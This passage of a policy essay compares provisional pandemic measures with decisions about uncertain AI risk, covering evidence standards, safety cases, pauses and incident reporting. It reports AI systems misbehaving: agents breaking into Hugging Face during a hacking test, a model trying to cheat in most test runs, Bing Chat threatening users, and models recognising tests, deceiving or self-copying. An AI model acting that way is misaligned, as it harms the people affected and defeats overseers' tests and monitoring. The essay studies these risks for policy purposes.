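The missing part is a way to end measures, and the elements of one already exist. The European Commission asked for precautionary measures to be provisional, Barosa and colleagues want review dates fixed in advance, and Public Health England attached a weekly review to its proposal for respirators. Together with the option value of a measure that can be withdrawn, these suggest a rule in five steps:

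1. Act on the least burdensome measure that is likely enough to help, given the harm from being wrong either way.
2. State the reason, including how uncertain it is and which figures matter most.
3. Set a date on which the measure ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it.
4. Collect data that could reverse the decision, starting on the first day.
5. Name the evidence that would end the measure before the date.

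In April 2020, officials could have advised people to wear cloth masks in crowded indoor places wherever infections were rising. They could have explained that the chance of masks cutting infections by at least a tenth was perhaps between 35 and 75 per cent, and that masks were cheap enough to be worth trying at either figure. The advice could have run for eight weeks while officials sent free masks to some towns before others, in random order, and had observers record how many people wore them and whether they stood closer together. Officials could have promised to drop the advice if infections fell below a stated level, or if a trial large enough to detect a cut of a twentieth in infections ruled out a cut of that size.

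A government may end a measure because the danger has passed or because the measure doesn't help, but governments mostly provided only for the first case. *Reopening under uncertainty*, a stress test of California's reopening plan, notes that many American states tied reopening to case counts, the share of positive tests or hospital capacity. Because these triggers don't show whether a measure ever helped, a useless one can stay in force as long as the epidemic lasts.

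The length of the trial period should depend on how soon the measure's effects can appear in the data. Because critical illness lags infection by about three weeks, a review after ten days would mostly reflect what happened before the measure began. For schools, a review after four or five weeks would allow one look at the results without losing half a term.

Reviews often achieve nothing. A preset date guarantees at most that a meeting takes place, although Barosa and colleagues write that such dates "guarantee that policymakers pause". Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers emergency powers for two years, with a review by the House of Commons every six months. Members of Parliament renewed the powers each time. Ministers gave up some of them early, but most of the rest ended only when the two years ran out. The third step therefore makes the measure lapse by default, so those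 who want to continue it bear the burden of proof. The drawback is that a useful measure may lapse at a bad moment because a government is distracted or a parliament is divided. That risk is acceptable for mask advice, which officials can reissue in an afternoon, but for hospital precautions during a surge it would be safer to require an explicit decision to continue or end them.

It would also help to have measures reviewed by people who did not introduce them. A committee that has defended its advice for months has a reputation to protect. The IPC Cell considered respirators on two successive days without changing its position.

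The other objection is that people lose trust when advice changes. Many Americans remember being told in March 2020 not to wear masks and in April to wear them, and some concluded that officials had misled them or did not know what they were doing. Agencies that expect this reaction have a reason to wait until they are sure, and then to stick to their advice.

The reaction to reversed advice probably depends on how certain the advice first sounded. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anna Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported five experiments with nearly 5,800 people. Giving a numerical range along with a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The experiments used statistics such as unemployment, not advice that officials later reversed, so they support stating uncertainty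 in numbers only indirectly. By contrast, the WHO stated as "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne, and could not correct this without admitting that it had been sure of something untrue.

Waiting can also damage trust, as it did in Norway before the March closure and, by one official's account, in Welsh hospitals that December. If an agency announces a review date, people at least know that a change is part of the plan. But a review date cannot prevent confusion if the advice changes every fortnight, and people will soon stop listening if the agency uses the procedure for every minor rule.

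The provisional rule works least well for measures that do most of their harm at the start. An authority cannot cancel a year's final examinations or cull a country's farmed mink as an eight-week trial, because it could not reverse either measure at the first review. In such cases it has to make a single decision and require stronger evidence before it acts.

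## What this implies for acting on uncertain AI risk

Governments and AI companies face a choice like the one health authorities faced in 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce useless or even harmful measures that become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Health authorities risked the same two errors with masks and schools.

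More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to the report, which covers general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task). The evidence it collects is uneven. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but the evidence about loss of control comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision.

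### How much proof the two sides want

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his call for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. As with the health agencies, it is hard to tell from such statements whether the lack of evidence was the reason for the decision or only a justification for it.

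The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks) is "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to check a forecast against. They therefore object to precaution based on such estimates and want policymakers to avoid committing themselves.

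Estimates of AI risk are poor. People who work on AI safety have informally put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 1 per cent to about 75 per cent, and no record of past forecasts shows whose estimate is closer. But declining to take a position leaves the default in place, which is that companies may build and release what they like unless a law forbids it. Someone who rejects every estimate still has to decide whether that default is acceptable.

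Casper and colleagues argue that a high evidence standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on the causes. Harms that are hard to measure attract less research, and companies with a stake in regulation fund much of the existing research. A system can also work well until it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did on its tenth flight.

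Casper and colleagues also note that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. They propose 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do more to meet them. Postponing these rules for lack of evidence would be self-defeating, since they are meant to supply it.

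The tobacco and fossil fuel examples are less persuasive than this last argument. Both dangers turned out to be real, and a list of delayed regulations chosen in hindsight leaves out the false alarms. Tobacco companies were also disputing existing evidence, whereas the evidence for loss of control is still thin. The history is a good reason to check who benefits when someone asks for more proof, but it can't show that the request is wrong.

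The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, for vague recommendations and for not disclosing five authors' industry ties. But in the sentence they quote, the article calls for a high standard of evidence only "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy". This resembles the reasoning behind the action threshold. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations. Like the two teams that reviewed the mask trials in April 2020, they can agree on much of the evidence and still disagree about what to do.

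In the month of the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues accepted evidence from modelling, simulation, historical cases and tests in which researchers try to make a system misbehave, and rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts. They contrasted this with medicine, where evidence-based policy has often given priority to randomised trials, and thought the science of AI too immature for such a ranking. They also recommended requiring companies to publish information about their systems, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after release. These are largely the kind of rules that Casper and colleagues want first.

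### What the evidence for loss of control amounts to

The most systematic assessment, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., October 2026), rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. These include strategic deception, self-preservation, self-copying to other computers without help, and "reward hacking", in which a system earns its training reward without doing what its developers intended. Three of the authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

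They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They gave six properties that grade, including strategic deception, which had the most studies. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. No property received the strongest grade for or against, and no study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use.

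"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, as "low certainty" does in GRADE, not how likely loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues say this explicitly, but health agencies shortened "low certainty" to "no evidence", and officials could easily do the same with "weakly plausible".

Good evidence from real conditions may never be available for the most dangerous properties of AI systems, because no responsible researcher would release a system to see whether it escapes. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to apply one evidence threshold to all AI risks. Requiring such evidence would resemble the demand that researchers grow live virus from the air around COVID-19 patients, which no one had done for measles either. But anyone can claim that proof of an imagined danger would be too dangerous to collect, so a lower standard needs some limit. The measures Uuk and colleagues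 request under the lower standard are modest. They ask regulators to invest in better evaluations and to avoid taking resources from risks with stronger evidence.

The assessment by Uuk and colleagues has three weaknesses. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, although that bias makes their cautious verdict more credible. Their finding on situational awareness also seems at odds with the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends heavily on how strictly one scores the studies.

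### Where the comparison with COVID-19 holds

In the first months of the pandemic, AI safety researchers debated what it implied for their field. Many had expected powerful AI to arrive gradually, and had hoped this would give people time to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem. The pessimists pointed out that governments had had all three advantages with COVID-19, after SARS and the news from Wuhan, and had still wasted February. Others replied that the two dangers differ too much for the comparison to be very informative. Five of the differences affect how much evidence to demand before acting.

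How much a delay matters depends on how fast the hazard grows. In March 2020 officials could count cases and deaths, though incompletely, whereas AI researchers can measure capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of task kept tripling each year, three weeks of waiting would add about 7 per cent to it, whereas three weeks at England's early rate of growth multiplied COVID-19 cases by about 55. One of the optimists in 2020 argued on similar grounds that the two months most governments took to react would be fast enough for AI. That is true of a committee waiting for a study, but by the time a law that takes three years was passed, the length of task would have grown at least 27-fold.

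Capability is also different from danger. Doctors knew roughly what share of infected people would die, but nobody knows how much the chance of catastrophe rises when an AI system can work alone for twice as long. The growth in danger therefore has to be inferred from the growth in capability, except in a few areas such as hacking, where tests measure a dangerous capability directly. Unlike a virus, which spreads unless people stop it, AI systems improve because companies pay for the work, and a company can stop its own work in a day.

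Developers can run trials of some safeguards, though not of the catastrophe itself, by putting two models through the same test and comparing them. In July 2026, AI agents from the American developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then built a test that offered models a similar opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and that the new model, Astra, never did. That difference is far larger than any mask trial found. But unlike a virus, an AI model may behave differently if it can recognise a test, so a good test result is weaker evidence than the same result would be in medicine.

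The third difference is who holds the data. Hospitals, universities and public agencies collected most of the evidence on COVID-19, and outside scientists could use published outbreak reports to challenge the WHO. Developers hold most of the evidence on advanced AI and have reasons to keep it private. If people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof, they have to make their case with evidence that the developers control. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, even for those who doubt that the risks are large.

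It is less clear that companies use their knowledge to overwhelm regulators. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little sign that industry controls regulators through public comments alone. But it counted citations, so it does not cover test results that companies never release.

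Decisions about AI vary as widely in their harms and reversibility as decisions in the pandemic did. A government can abolish a reporting duty with little lasting damage. A long halt to AI development would delay medical and scientific benefits, and people who missed a treatment because of the delay could not make up for it later. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is therefore one of the least reversible acts in this field, while a short delay to test the model first leaves the developer free to publish or withhold them.

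Spillovers also matter, as they did between regions with strict and loose COVID-19 rules. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping while its competitors carry on.

The last difference is whether small failures give warning. One reply to the pessimists in 2020 was that the causes of bad behaviour in AI would probably stay much the same as systems became more powerful, so developers could learn from early failures. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this, and OpenAI responded to its failures better than governments had responded to SARS. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored access to some users. It also changed how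 it ran its research after the break-in at Hugging Face.

But incidents continued, and a developer can learn only from failures that it notices and survives. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might be unable to detect the worst losses of control or recover from them. The record of small failures is therefore useful for ordinary accidents and the early stages of larger ones, but it provides little evidence about a system that can hide what it does.

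### Incident reporting and a training pause

The action threshold gives very different results for a cheap AI measure and a costly one. The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and other people would choose different ones.

Suppose a law requires developers to report serious failures to a public body. The law works if a report leads someone to fix a fault in time to prevent a serious accident. Its drawbacks are paperwork, false alarms and some loss of commercial secrecy. Now suppose all leading developers pause their largest training runs for six months. The pause works if it prevents a catastrophe. If the next generation of models would have a 5 per cent chance of causing one without the pause, and six months of extra safety work would have a 20 per cent chance of preventing it, the pause has a 1 per cent chance of working.

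| | Incident reporting | Pause, if a catastrophe is very bad | Pause, if it is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit if it works | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss if it does not | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Action threshold | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Assumed chance that it works | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Result | Adopt | Do not adopt | Adopt |

The case for reporting holds even if these guesses are far off. The chance that reporting works would have to fall to a fifth of the assumed figure before the decision became close. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore has little force against it, especially since the probability depends on ordinary kinds of failure that have already occurred.

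Their objection is much stronger against the pause. The result depends on the size of the catastrophe, which is partly a matter of how much weight one gives to people not yet born. It also depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the next generation of models has a 2 per cent rather than a 5 per cent chance of causing one, the pause falls below the threshold even in the last column. Treating the catastrophe as infinitely bad would justify almost any measure, as in the argument from ruin.

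A short pause to repair a known fault differs from a long one taken out of general caution. Suppose a two-week pause loses 8 units of value, about a thirteenth of the loss from a six-month pause, and prevents another break-in that would lose 100 units. The short pause is then justified if the chance of another break-in is above about 7 per cent. Right after one break-in, with the fault still open, the chance would clearly be higher than that.

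Reporting has another benefit that the table leaves out. A few years of incident reports would show whether failures were becoming more frequent or more serious, which could change the decision about a long pause. This is the best reason for the order that Casper and colleagues recommend. But that order depends on warnings arriving before a disaster, and a government that finds the dangers plausible enough should not delay every costly measure until it has a full set of reports.

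*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their controls. This closely matches the provisional rule for pandemics, but under that rule officials also name in advance the evidence that would end a measure. This step is essential for an AI pause, because someone can always say that six more months of research would make the next model safer.

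### Who now has to prove what

The burden of proof has already begun to shift, mostly inside companies. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

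OpenAI acted without waiting to establish that Astra could do this. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored it wherever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new security requirements. This follows the same logic as Hallett's rule for plausible routes of transmission, but OpenAI's version is easier to apply because it specifies which precautions to take. If the precautions were not specified, a requirement to rule out danger could block every future model, since no test can prove that a model lacks an ability.

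The precautions delayed training and required more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On 28 August it restarted a paused large run after putting new security requirements in place, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It planned to release the model anyway, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

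In this case, OpenAI acted before the evidence was complete and gained more than three weeks of protection against a capability it then confirmed. One correct alarm is not enough to estimate how often such alarms will be false. But most of the measures were easy to relax, and the company acted on a specific test result.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further, stating that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used such arguments. This rule would halt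 a training run if the evidence were missing, whereas the SB 1047 veto treated missing evidence as a reason not to regulate.

The proposal was more modest than that contrast suggests. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the first guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models. They included tamper-proof records of what agents do and a requirement to stop work if a model recognised too often that it was being tested. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it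 needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

OpenAI still judges its own evidence. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee them. A drug company also has to prove that its product is safe, but a regulator judges the evidence and can refuse approval. In September OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would include incident reporting, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models or for requiring tests before release. Some duties are already law, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

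A company can withdraw a commitment it made voluntarily. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, dropped its safety policy's unconditional pledge to pause. Such a pledge requires a developer to stop if it cannot show that its safeguards are adequate. Without it, continuing is again the default in at least some cases. The threshold formula suggests one argument for the change. If competitors carry on, a company that pauses alone prevents only the danger from its own models, so pausing has less benefit but most of the same drawbacks. However, every company can make this argument, and if all of them accept it, none will stop. It is therefore a better argument for a rule that binds every company than for having no pledge.

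InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by 1 December Anthropic had decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that it said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also presented proposals for legislation on the pace of development. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a defined capability level. They complained that OpenAI had paused its own work, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

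Their proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It also depends on a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Until outsiders can verify such figures, a developer would decide both when it must prove its model safe and whether it has done so.
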